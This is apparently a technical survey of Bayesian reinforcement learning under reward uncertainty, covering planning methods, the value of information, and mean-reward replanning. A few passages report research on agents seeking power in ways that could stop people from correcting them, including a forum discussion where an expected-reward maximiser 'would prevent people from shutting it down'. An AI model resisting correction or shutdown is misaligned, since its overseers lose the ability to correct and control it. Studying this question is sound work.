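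Guez and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.95. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 or 0, and the agent's belief about its success rate is a Beta(17, 19) distribution, which has a mean of 0.47. The mean-reward policy takes the sure 0.5 and never switches, because it learns nothing about the other option. The uncertain option has an index of 0.5044, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries it. The agent can keep using that option if it turns out to be good and return to the sure 0.5 if it doesn't.

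### Searching with sampled models

One approach to larger problems is to compute an approximate policy for every belief in advance. BEETLE, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues survey, represents values as polynomials in the unknown parameters. The number of terms grows exponentially with the planning horizon unless the method keeps replacing the polynomials with shorter ones. The alternative is to plan only from the agent's current belief and explore only the promising parts of the tree.

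Guez and colleagues' Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning, or BAMCP, works this way. It estimates the value of each action by running many simulations:

1. Draw one model of the world from the current belief.
2. Starting from the current situation, follow the tree downwards. At each node $h$, take the action with the highest $Q(h,a)+u\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(h,a)}$, and let the sampled model determine the outcome.
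3. On leaving the part of the tree explored so far, add a new node and finish the simulation with a simple default policy. This last stretch is called a rollout.
4. Add the return to the averages of all the nodes visited.

$Q(h,a)$ is the average return so far from action $a$ at node $h$, $N$ counts visits, and the constant $u$ controls how often the search tries actions that look worse. When the planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, updates its belief with what it actually observes, and searches again.

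BAMCP applies Bayes' rule only to real observations, never inside the tree. The agent's belief should still change along each branch, and the sampling produces this change. Suppose 1,000 simulations of the running example begin by asking a question that gets the right answer 80% of the time. About 500 of them draw $R_1$, and 400 of these receive the answer $R_1$. Of the 500 that draw $R_2$, 100 receive the answer $R_1$ by mistake. So 500 simulations reach the node for that answer, and $R_1$ is true in 80% of them, as Bayes' rule requires. Guez and colleagues prove that this holds at every node and that the search converges to the Bayes-optimal values. The method needs only samples from the current belief, which Markov chain Monte Carlo provides.

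In a maze with 264 states, where an agent collects flags and delivers them to a goal, BAMCP earned an average of 965 over 20,000 steps. The best of three rival methods with the same limit on planning time earned 671. (An older method had reached 818, but its computing time isn't known.) The agent knew the rewards in this test and had to learn the layout. In another test, closer to the reward problem, the agent could move freely on an infinite grid but didn't know which cells contained rewards. Some rows and columns were richer than others, so each reward it found was evidence about many other cells. BAMCP did well, but earned less when Guez and colleagues gave it a prior that confused the rows with the columns.

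The guarantee of convergence can be misleading when information costs something. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) studies an agent that sees its reward only when it pays for it. The example is a medical trial with cheap treatments, in which each doctor's evaluation of a patient costs £5,000. The patient's outcome counts whether or not anybody pays for the evaluation. The paper turns this into a Bayes-adaptive MDP by splitting every action into a paid and a free version, with the belief changing only after the paid one.

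Schulze and Evans first tested BAMCP on two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, where observing a result reduces the return by 0.5. Given 30 choices, a Bayes-optimal agent always observes at the start. BAMCP almost never did, even with 200,000 simulations per decision, and its returns were close to those of random choice. Schulze and Evans describe a vicious circle. Observing raises the return only in simulations that use the information well afterwards, and BAMCP's rollouts don't. The search therefore estimates that observing isn't worth the 0.5 reduction, and the agent never gathers the data that could improve its rollout policy.

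Their version, BAMCP++, lets the rollout policy learn from the payments it makes within a simulation. It also runs several rollouts from each new node before judging the actions there, so one unlucky rollout doesn't lead it to reject a useful payment. With more than 15 choices, BAMCP++ earned nearly as much as an agent that knew the better option but had to pay for up to three results. With 12 choices, it still failed to find that paying was worthwhile.

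BAMCP++ also learned which rewards are worth observing. In one test, the agent passes through two states with only one available action before it reaches a fork. Knowing the rewards in those two states can't affect any decision, since the agent will receive them anyway. The agent observed rewards, and took the penalty for doing so, only at the fork, as a Bayes-optimal agent would.

BAMCP++'s advantage disappeared in larger problems. Schulze and Evans compared it with a simple rule under which the agent queries the reward the first few times it takes each action in each state. On 25 random five-state problems, BAMCP++ averaged 60.2 and the simple rule 55.7. In a ten-state problem lasting 250 steps, where the agent's choice of path at the start depended on all the later rewards, BAMCP++ scored 32.9 and the simple rule 42.9. The search tree was far larger in this problem, but BAMCP++ ran the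 same number of simulations.

### Policies trained on sampled tasks

A designer can do most of the computation in advance instead of searching before every action. The designer draws a reward function from the prior, runs a policy in a simulator, scores it by that reward function, and repeats with a new draw. The policy's average score estimates $J(\pi)$, its expected return under the prior. Training that raises this average therefore pushes the policy towards the Bayes-optimal one, provided the policy can respond to the evidence it has seen.

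Bayesian Policy Optimization, a method by Lee and colleagues, supplies the evidence as an explicit belief. A separate program applies Bayes' rule at each simulated step and gives the current state and belief to a neural network, which picks the action. The program only has to update the belief along the path the simulation takes, rather than along every branch of a tree. The method clearly beat policies based on a single best estimate in tasks where the agent had to seek out information. When the agent received the information without seeking it, acting on the best estimate did about as well. This kind of training guarantees only a local optimum.

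Zintgraf and colleagues' method, VariBAD, learns the belief update as well. A recurrent neural network, called the encoder, reads the history of states, actions and rewards and produces a normal distribution $q$ over a short vector $m$, which stands for the unknown task. A decoder tries to predict the whole episode from $m$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q(\cdot\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H}\mid m)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

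where $\tau_{:t}$ is the history so far and $\tau_{:H}$ is the full episode. The first term favours a belief that predicts the rest of the episode as well as the part already seen, so the encoder learns to draw conclusions about places the agent hasn't visited. The second is a penalty for changing the belief more than the evidence warrants. The policy sees $q$, including its spread, and so can act differently when it is unsure. Because the task doesn't change during an episode, one fixed $m$ is enough.

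Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in an unknown cell. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere, and it returns to the start every 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the cells systematically, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. Posterior sampling needed six episodes, because its agent guesses a goal, walks straight there and then guesses again. In harder tests with simulated robots, VariBAD was one of only two methods that adapted to a new task within the first episode.

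The grid is a fair test of reward uncertainty, since only the goal differs between tasks, but the agent sees its rewards. The same training could work for hidden rewards if the history contained answers or demonstrations instead, because the designer draws the reward function and can still use it to score the policy. More seriously, the policy is good only for the distribution of tasks it was trained on. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on an unfamiliar kind of task, both the belief update and the policy's response to it would be wrong. VariBAD also lacks BAMCP's guarantee of convergence.

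A designer may already have a good policy for each candidate, because solving one ordinary MDP is much easier than solving the Bayes-adaptive one. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2020) calls such policies "clairvoyant experts", since each is computed as if its candidate were certain to be true. The paper points out that a combination of these experts, for example one that weights each expert's advice by the probability of its candidate, never seeks information. In the running example, one expert recommends A and the other B. Neither would ask a question, because each treats the reward as already known, and neither would take the compromise C.

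Their method keeps the experts and trains a second policy to correct their combined advice. The correction can be small when the belief is nearly certain, and training can concentrate on situations where the experts disagree. They prove that, in theory, each round of training improves the corrected policy or leaves it as good as before, until it reaches a local optimum. In simulations of a car driving among pedestrians with unknown destinations, and of a robot arm reaching for a can whose position was known only roughly, the corrected policy did better than the combined experts alone.

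### Combining demonstrations with exploration

Demonstrations can tell an agent a lot about the reward function, but they may not show it how to gather information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by watching people, who can feel whether a fruit is ripe. The robot can't feel this, so it should look at a fruit from several sides when it is unsure, but it never sees anyone do so because people don't need to.

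The main test case is a pair of doors with gold behind one and a tiger behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the one with the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the right door. An agent that merely copies the expert sees her open each door half the time, so it picks one at random and gets −45 on average, ignoring discounting. An agent that listens first gets 9 if it hears perfectly.

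Vuorio and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. It infers a posterior over reward functions from the demonstrations, taking into account that the expert knew something the agent doesn't.
2. It rescales the rewards to a fixed range and adds a prior for the reward of exploratory actions, such as listening.
3. It computes a Bayes-optimal policy that learns about the hidden fact, here the position of the tiger, as it acts.

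The agent gets no further evidence about the reward function once it starts to act, and the reward function doesn't depend on where the tiger is. The theorem about fixed beliefs therefore applies, and the third step can replace the posterior over reward functions with its mean at no loss. The agent can't average over the tiger's position in the same way, because that would give a process in which each door leads to gold half the time and listening is useless. It has to keep a belief about the tiger's position and plan for how that belief will change.

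The demonstrations contain no evidence about the reward for listening, because the expert never listens. The designer has to supply a prior for it, expressed as a fraction $k$ of the highest possible reward. Agents listened for longer and found the gold more often when the expected $k$ was close to 1 than when it was low. At exactly 1, listening was worth as much as the gold, and some agents never stopped listening. On a larger grid that the agent saw as an image, a policy trained without this prior began by choosing a door at random. A policy trained with a suitable prior did about as well as one trained on a hand-written reward function, and a range of middle values for the expected $k$ worked.

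These experiments used the exact belief about the hidden fact instead of a learned one, and the designer had to specify in advance which actions counted as exploration. Both would be harder to arrange for the fruit-picking robot.

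## What the mean-reward policy loses when evidence is still to come

Bayes-optimal planning takes a lot of computation, so a designer would want to know beforehand how much it could improve on the mean-reward policy. The improvement can't exceed what the agent would gain by learning the true reward function before its first action, and the designer can find this limit without solving the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

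### The value of reward information

An agent that knows the true reward function $R_i$ can get the optimal value $V^*(s,R_i)$. If it doesn't know $R_i$ yet but will learn it before acting, it expects the average of these values over its belief. If it learns nothing, the mean-reward policy gives it $V^*(s,\bar R)$. The value of reward information is the difference:

$$\mathrm{VRI}(s,b)=\sum_i b(R_i)\,V^*(s,R_i)-V^*(s,\bar R)$$

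In the running example this is 10 − 3 = 7.

The difference is never negative. Under each candidate, the mean-reward policy has value at most $V^*(s,R_i)$, so its average value over the candidates is at most the first term. When the dynamics are known, that average equals $V^*(s,\bar R)$, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. The difference is zero only if the mean-reward policy is optimal for every candidate that has positive probability.

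The Bayes-optimal policy also gets at most $V^*(s,R_i)$ under each candidate. On average it does at least as well as the mean-reward policy, since an agent is always free to follow that policy and ignore the evidence. Its value $V^*(s,b)$ therefore lies between the two terms, and

$$0\;\le\;V^*(s,b)-V^*(s,\bar R)\;\le\;\mathrm{VRI}(s,b)$$

Dimitrakakis (2009), in *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*, proves a version that also covers unknown dynamics. The lower bound is then the average value of the optimal policy for the mean MDP, which replaces both the unknown transition probabilities and the rewards with their means. He estimates the upper bound by sampling models from the belief, solving each one and averaging their optimal values. With known dynamics and 1,000 sampled reward functions, computing both bounds requires solving 1,001 ordinary planning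 problems, one for each sample and one for the mean reward.

The limit can be far above the actual gain. In the running example, an agent that cannot observe its rewards or ask anyone about them gains nothing from Bayes-optimal planning, although the value of reward information is still 7.

*Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (Dimitrakakis, 2011) gives a bound that depends instead on how far the belief can move. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and the absolute changes in the candidates' probabilities never add up to more than $\varepsilon$. Then planning with the belief held fixed loses at most $\varepsilon\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most $r_{\max}$, the largest reward for a single step. If only the rewards are uncertain, one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ can be dropped. The error in each step's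 mean reward is then at most $\varepsilon\, r_{\max}$, and in this example the discounted errors add up to at most a tenth of $r_{\max}$.

### When evidence is worth nothing

The mean-reward policy loses nothing compared with the Bayes-optimal policy if no evidence will come, or if evidence comes only after the last choice that matters. For example, learning which flight a customer would have preferred doesn't help an assistant that has already bought her a non-refundable ticket and has nothing else to book.

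Evidence that arrives in time is also worth nothing if no observation would change what the agent does. Suppose option C in the running example were worth 7 instead of 3. An answer that is right 80% of the time raises the mean reward of A or B to 6.4 at most, so the agent takes C whatever the answer is. Learning the truth for certain would still add 3 to the expected reward.

This test has to consider everything the agent might observe before it chooses together, not each observation separately. With C back at 3, a single answer that is right 60% of the time never changes the choice. But two such answers agree 52% of the time, and when they do, the probability of the candidate they name rises to 0.69. The matching option then has a mean reward of 4.46. Two free answers are therefore worth 0.52 · 4.46 + 0.48 · 3 − 3 = 0.76, although the first alone is worth nothing.

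Good argued in 1967 for the general principle that an agent maximising expected utility should always accept free, relevant information. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that this argument assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that doubts this may have good reason to refuse the information. Suppose the agent in the running example is about to hear the truth, but thinks that with probability $q$ it will confuse the two candidates and confidently take the wrong option. It expects $10-18q$ from listening, which is less than the 3 it gets from C if $q$ is above 7/18, or about 0.39.

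The value of reward information is also an expectation under the agent's own belief, so if the observation model is wrong, evidence can lower the true return even though the agent expected to benefit. This happened to the agent that overrated a person's rationality and got 2.7 instead of 3.

### When the true reward function arrives later

An agent may have to act before it learns what it should be doing. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of an Uber driver without a passenger. The driver doesn't know where the next customer will want to go, but can wait where it is easy to pick up many likely customers.

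Their model is an assistance game, in which a person knows the reward function, an assistant doesn't, and the same function measures how well both have done. The person reveals the whole function at a random step $t$, which the assistant can't influence. The assistant gets no other evidence. Rewards depend only on the state.

Once the assistant knows the true reward function, it should follow an optimal policy for that function. The open question is how to behave until then. Let $\bar V^*(s)=\sum_i b(R_i)V^*(s,R_i)$ be the expected optimal value from state $s$ after the revelation. A policy $\pi$ for the waiting period then has the expected return

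$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k\bar R(s_k)+\gamma^t\,\bar V^*(s_t)\right]$$

The mean reward function appears in the sum because the assistant's behaviour before step $t$ can't depend on which candidate is true. The other term measures how good the assistant's position is when it learns which candidate is true.

Turner and colleagues state this result, their Theorem 2.7, in terms of a quantity they call POWER, which measures how well an agent in a given state could pursue whichever goal turns out to be the true one:

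$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\bar V^*(s)-\bar R(s)\right)$$

It leaves out the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. Substituting it into the formula for $J$ gives

$$(1-\gamma)J(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^k\bar R(s_k)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}(s_t)\right]$$

If every state has the same POWER, the mean-reward policy is optimal even while the agent waits for evidence. If every state instead has the same mean reward, only POWER matters. As the expected wait grows without limit, maximising the mean reward becomes optimal.

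The best behaviour usually depends on how long the assistant has already waited. This complication disappears if the person reveals the reward function with the same probability $p$ at every step, starting with step 1. The assistant is still waiting after step $k$ with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the revelation comes exactly at step $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$. Collecting the terms for each step gives

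$$J(\pi)=\bar R(s_0)+\frac{1}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\big((1-p)\gamma\big)^k\Big((1-p)\bar R(s_k)+p\,\bar V^*(s_k)\Big)\right]$$

Apart from constants, this is the return in an ordinary MDP. According to Theorem 2.9, the assistant should therefore maximise the reward function

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\bar V^*(s)$$

with the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. Finding $\bar V^*$ takes one planning problem for each candidate, and finding the policy takes one more. The belief doesn't have to be part of the state. If a designer knows only that the wait will average some number of steps, Turner and colleagues recommend setting $p$ to 1 divided by that number, because the resulting distribution assumes the least beyond its mean.

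In a small example of the trade-off, the discount factor is 0.9 and two candidate reward functions are equally likely. From a start state with no reward, an agent must move to K or H. In K it receives 1 at every step forever under either candidate, so $\bar V^*(K)=10$. H gives no reward but has two exits that the agent can use at any time. One exit leads to a reward of 20/9 per step forever and the other to an equal loss, and which exit is which depends on which candidate is true. Once the agent knows the true candidate, H is worth 20.

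The mean-reward policy moves to K, where the mean reward is 1 instead of 0. The theorem gives $(1-p)\cdot1+10p$ for K and $20p$ for H, so the agent should wait in H when $p$ is above 1/11.

| Chance of revelation per step | $R'(K)$ | $R'(H)$ | Expected return through K | Expected return through H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 1/11 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4 | 9 | 12.9 |
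| 1 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 18 |

The value of reward information at the start is 18 − 9 = 9. The mean-reward policy loses 3.9 when $p$ is 0.2 and the full 9 when the agent learns the true reward function right after the first move. Replanning doesn't prevent this loss, because an agent in K can't leave, even after it learns the true reward function.

The theorem takes $p$ as given, and this assumption may fail when an agent shares its environment with people. Turner and colleagues warn that a POWER-seeking agent might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach.

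### A test with side effects

The same paper uses the formula for $J$ to score agents designed to avoid side effects, such as breaking furniture on the way across a room. Such an agent receives a reward function that may omit something important. If the designer will correct the reward function later, a good agent should do nothing irreversible before then.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method they had published earlier, against an agent that maximised only the task reward. An AUP agent maximises the task reward minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue 20 randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing. In the gridworld Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it. In Damage, the agent may bump into a pacing person.

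Each agent acted for ten steps. Its score was its return over those steps under a true reward function it had not seen, plus the discounted optimal value from the state it ended in. The discount factor was 0.996, so a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 250. The table shows how much higher the AUP agent scored than the other agent.

| True reward function | Options | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
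| 1,000 random functions, mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random functions, median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1 for the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The negative of that function | −2 | −20 |

The AUP agent did better on 78% of the random functions in Options but on only 49% in Damage, and Turner and colleagues don't know why the two environments differ. They call the large differences in the third row unsurprising, since they designed AUP for these cases. In the more informative last row, the designer turns out to want the side effect, but the AUP agent still loses little because it can cause the side effect after the correction.

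Neither agent maximised $R'$, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the mean-reward policy loses. The random functions have the same mean in every state, so a mean-reward agent would be indifferent between all policies. The experiment shows that an agent that avoids side effects scores better, at least in two small environments. Turner and colleagues have not proved that AUP is ever an optimal solution to their game.

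### Does uncertainty make an agent cautious?

Michael Cohen argues in a short forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, that an agent that expects no more evidence about its goal follows the mean-reward policy, however uncertain it is. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make an agent act conservatively.

Cohen proposes looking instead at expected information gain, which measures how far the belief is likely to move. It is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief after $m$ more steps from the present belief. In the running example, the expected information gain is one bit if somebody will tell the agent the truth and zero if nobody will, while the uncertainty is one bit in both cases.

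Rohin Shah largely agreed in the same thread. He said he talks about uncertainty because the change one makes to the code is to replace a known reward function with a distribution over reward functions. He accepted that this change makes a difference only while the agent still has something to learn.

An agent has reason to keep its options open when information will arrive by itself, as in state H, but an agent that has to act to get information may do better by taking a risk. In the running example, an agent that will learn nothing takes C, the safe option, because the mean reward function already includes the possible loss of 8 from A or B. Now suppose the agent chooses twice, sees its rewards without noise, and doesn't discount. Taking A first has a mean reward of 1 and reveals the true reward function, so the agent expects 1 + 10 = 11 in total, compared with 6 from taking C twice.

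The number of bits is also a poor measure of what information is worth. If C were worth 12, learning the truth would still provide one bit, but the agent would take C whatever it learned.

Cohen also wrote that expected information gain falls to zero "pretty fast" as the agent follows its policy. Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the limit, not the speed. Cohen conceded this, but said he believed that the gains sum to a finite amount over all time and so must shrink faster than $1/t$. A finite total makes sense when there are finitely many candidates, since the agent can't expect to learn more than its initial uncertainty. But a finite total doesn't guarantee that rate, because occasional larger gains could continue if they became rare enough.

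Cohen noted in the discussion that if learning does stop, the agent needs to know the true reward function well by then. He suggested that this might mean having enough evidence to identify the optimal policy. Shah thought this too strict, since a household robot can be useful without finding the best cleaning schedule.

Shah doubts that uncertainty can be relied on in a superintelligent AI, because it is hard to write down a distribution that certainly includes the true reward function, and because the designer has to choose an observation model that no fact about the world can confirm. If both problems were somehow solved, he would be content with an agent that maximises expected reward under its belief, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. He calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means willing to accept correction.

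### Rewards that cost something to see

In some problems the agent decides at every step whether to gather evidence about the reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study one in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, the same problem that Schulze and Evans study, in which an agent sees a reward only if it accepts a penalty $c$.

An agent that plans only for the mean reward never accepts a loss of $c$ to observe a reward, for the same reason that it never asks a question. Schulze and Evans show that several standard exploration methods fail in the same way. Optimistic methods add a bonus to uncertain rewards and then plan as if the result were known. Thompson sampling draws one model from the belief and plans as if that model were true. Because both treat the rewards as known, neither has a reason to accept the loss to learn about them. A Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action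 from experience, learns to stop observing rewards because observing always lowers an action's value by $c$.

In a bandit problem, the optimal agent looks for a number of rounds and then never looks again. If looking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be next round either, because the agent will know the same and have less time to use what it learns. Krueger and colleagues also show that the problem is harder in the long run when each look reduces the agent's reward. Over $n$ rounds, the worst-case loss compared with always choosing the best option grows like $n^{2/3}$, rather than $n^{1/2}$ when looking is free. If two options are nearly equal, choosing the slightly worse one loses little reward, but every look at it subtracts the full $c$.

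There is no equivalent of the Gittins index here, because the choice between two options can depend on a third. Dynamic programming over beliefs would need on the order of $10^{48}$ states for one of their test problems, with six options and 10,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues therefore try several simpler rules:

- First-N, the simple rule compared with BAMCP++ earlier, looks at each reward the first $N$ times.
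- Simulated query rollout tries several values of $N$ on environments drawn from the belief and uses the best.
- Value-of-information rules estimate how much better the agent would do if it knew one particular reward, and look at that reward more often when the estimate is high or $c$ is low.
- The mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH) estimates how many looks it would take to change the agent's mind about the best option. It pays only if their total cost is less than a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now.

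MCCH counts several looks at once because a single result usually wouldn't change which option seems best.

In bandit tests with query costs of 2 and 50, MCCH never quite beat the other rules but was more robust to changes in query cost. In a ten-state environment where most rewards were unavoidable, the value-of-information rules did best because they didn't query those rewards. Simulated query rollout did better on a chain with a reward only at the far end. Never querying did remarkably well on the chain when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and an optimistic prior, and they caution against treating their results as a rigorous evaluation.

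Schulze and Evans's full results extend the comparison of BAMCP++ and First-N to include MCCH and seven more problems. Each look at a reward cost 0.5. In the "late fork" problems, the agent's only real choice comes at the end of an episode. In the "early fork" problems, it comes at the start and determines which rewards follow. The best possible return without paying is 30 over 30 episodes and 50 over 50 episodes.

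| Problem | BAMCP++ | MCCH | First-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 random five-state problems | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Early fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Late fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
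| Late fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Early fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ has the highest average in every 30-episode problem, and First-N has the highest in every 50-episode problem, where the agent has longer to benefit from looking at everything. MCCH did worst overall, even though Schulze and Evans tuned it separately for each kind of problem and tuned the other two only once, on random problems. They note that these environments suited First-N because all rewards were 0 or 1 and the best actions were rarely almost tied, so one value of $N$ worked throughout. If some rewards were much noisier than others, an agent would have to look at them many more times.

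On the random problems, BAMCP++ collected more reward than First-N without looking more often. This suggests that it chose better what to look at.

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty. In a monitored MDP, a process called the monitor determines which rewards the agent sees, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button. The agent also receives a penalty for seeing rewards while the monitor is on. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins might be equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button.

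Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, for instance because a human supervisor is never there in the evening. The agent in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) explores until it has probably seen every reward it can see, and then assumes the worst about the rest. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which, so it takes the gold. A Bayesian agent would use its prior instead. Since it can never get evidence about the left-hand path, the mean-reward policy is optimal for that choice, and it goes left if the treasure is probable enough.

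## Replanning with the mean and correcting for what it ignores

An agent that plans for the mean reward function can still learn from experience if it takes one step, updates its belief from what it observes, computes the new mean and plans again. Cozzolino and his co-authors suggested this for unknown transitions in 1965, and it remains popular because each round requires solving only one ordinary planning problem. In *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) call it a myopic approximation of Bayesian planning. Each plan assumes that the agent's belief will stay the same, even though it changes as the agent acts.

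### When replanning loses nothing

In the exact Bellman equation, an action affects the future through the next physical state and the next belief. If neither depends on the action, the future is worth the same for every action, so the Bayes-optimal action is the one with the highest mean reward. The replanning agent also picks this action. This is the case, for example, when an assistant books a separate trip for a customer every month and she tells it afterwards how she ranks all the flights, regardless of which one it booked.

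Both conditions matter. In the earlier choice between K and H, the agent gets the evidence whatever it does, but it can't leave K once it has moved there. In the running example with repeated choices and visible rewards, every option stays available, but the evidence depends on what the agent chooses. The replanning agent takes C every round because it learns nothing from C that would change its plan. Over 100 rounds it collects 300, while an agent that tries A once and then takes the best option expects 1 + 99 · 10 = 991.

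An agent can also get stuck on the worse option when every option is informative. Suppose each of two options gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent starts with a uniform belief about each success rate. After two successes and one failure with option 1, its mean estimate is 3/5 for option 1 and 1/2 for option 2. It will stay with option 1 until the number of failures equals the number of successes. If option 1's true success rate $p$ is above 1/2, the chance that this never happens is $2-1/p$. Averaged over the agent's belief about $p$, the chance that it never tries option 2 is 3/8. In 23% of those cases option 2 is better, and more time doesn't help, because the agent's belief about an untried option doesn't change.

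*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a general bound for rewards between 0 and 1. If the prior means of two independent options differ by $\Delta$, then with probability at least $\Delta$ the replanning agent never tries the one with the lower mean. The proof uses the fact that the agent's expected future estimate equals its current one. In the example, let $q$ be the probability that the estimate for option 1 ever falls to 0.5 or below. The estimate is at most 0.5 when that happens and at most 1 otherwise, so the current estimate of 0.6 can't exceed $0.5q+(1-q)$. Hence $q$ is at most 0.8, and with probability at least 0.2 the agent never switches.

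Researchers usually measure such a failure by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best option from the start. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) shows that if every success rate has positive prior density, the replanning agent's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of choices, so its average loss per choice never shrinks to zero.

Planning a few steps ahead isn't enough to prevent this. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study a series of decision-makers who each make a fixed number of choices. Each sees all earlier results and plans optimally for their own choices only, with a small penalty for every try. Together they act like an agent that values information only for its next few choices. They still give up on the better option with positive probability, for every pair of Beta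 priors, and their regret grows linearly.

However, Banihashem and colleagues cite results in which pure exploitation does nearly as well as possible because circumstances vary enough from one choice to the next. An online shop with very different customers may be an example. Its best guess about which product to offer differs from customer to customer, so it tries many products without deliberately exploring.

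The opposite case is a false belief that the agent keeps confirming by taking the same option, which *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls a decoy. We can add a third candidate to the running example, under which A and B are both worth −8 and C is worth 3. If $R_1$ is true but early noisy results have pointed to the third candidate, the agent takes C and gets about 3 each time, as it expected.

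### Unknown dynamics

When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities either, it can average those too and plan in the mean MDP. This adds an error even if the agent will receive no more evidence. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, but it involves products of transition probabilities, and the average of a product generally isn't the product of the averages.

Consider a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. To fetch a parcel worth 1, an agent has to go through the door twice, and a failed attempt ends the task. The plan succeeds with probability 0.5. In the mean MDP, the door opens half the time on each attempt, independently, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.25. An agent that plans in the mean MDP would rather take a safe 0.4. If $p$ is the unknown probability that the door opens, the size of the error is

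$$\mathbb{E}[p^2]-(\mathbb{E}[p])^2=\mathrm{Var}(p)=0.25$$

The mean MDP can also be too optimistic. If the agent has to go through the door only once but may try twice, the mean MDP gives a success probability of 0.75 because it treats the two tries as independent, even though a door that stays shut the first time will stay shut the second time. Replanning helps only after the agent has tried the door, so it doesn't help an agent that took the safe option worth 0.4.

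Another error appears when rewards and dynamics are correlated in the agent's beliefs. For example, one of two rooms is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent doesn't know which. A lever always leads to the valuable room, so pulling it is worth 1. In the mean MDP, the lever leads to each room half the time and each room is worth 0.5, so pulling it is worth 0.5, and the agent wrongly prefers a safe reward of 0.7. Each average is correct, but averaging the rewards and dynamics separately loses the fact that the lever leads to the left room exactly when that room is the valuable one.

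If the agent's beliefs about rewards and dynamics are independent and it will get no more evidence, it can still average the rewards without loss, because the theorem for known dynamics applies separately to each possible set of transition probabilities. The agent only has to keep the distribution over dynamics instead of replacing it with a mean.

Dimitrakakis (2011) does this by working backwards from the last step and storing a separate value for each candidate world. In each state, the method picks the action with the highest average value across these worlds. Going through the door twice has value 1 in one world and 0 in the other, which averages to the correct 0.5, and the lever has value 1 in both. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so for large sets Dimitrakakis uses a sample from the belief. The result isn't always the best policy that ignores history,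 because the method treats arriving in a state as no evidence about which world is real. It also plans with a fixed belief, so the agent still doesn't seek information on purpose.

### Bonuses that shrink with experience

One remedy is to keep the mean MDP but add a bonus to the reward for actions the agent knows little about. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, assume known rewards between 0 and 1 and unknown transitions. Their agent plans for the reward

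$$\tilde R(s,a)=R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, plus some imaginary tries that express the strength of the prior. After each step it updates its belief and its bonuses and plans again.

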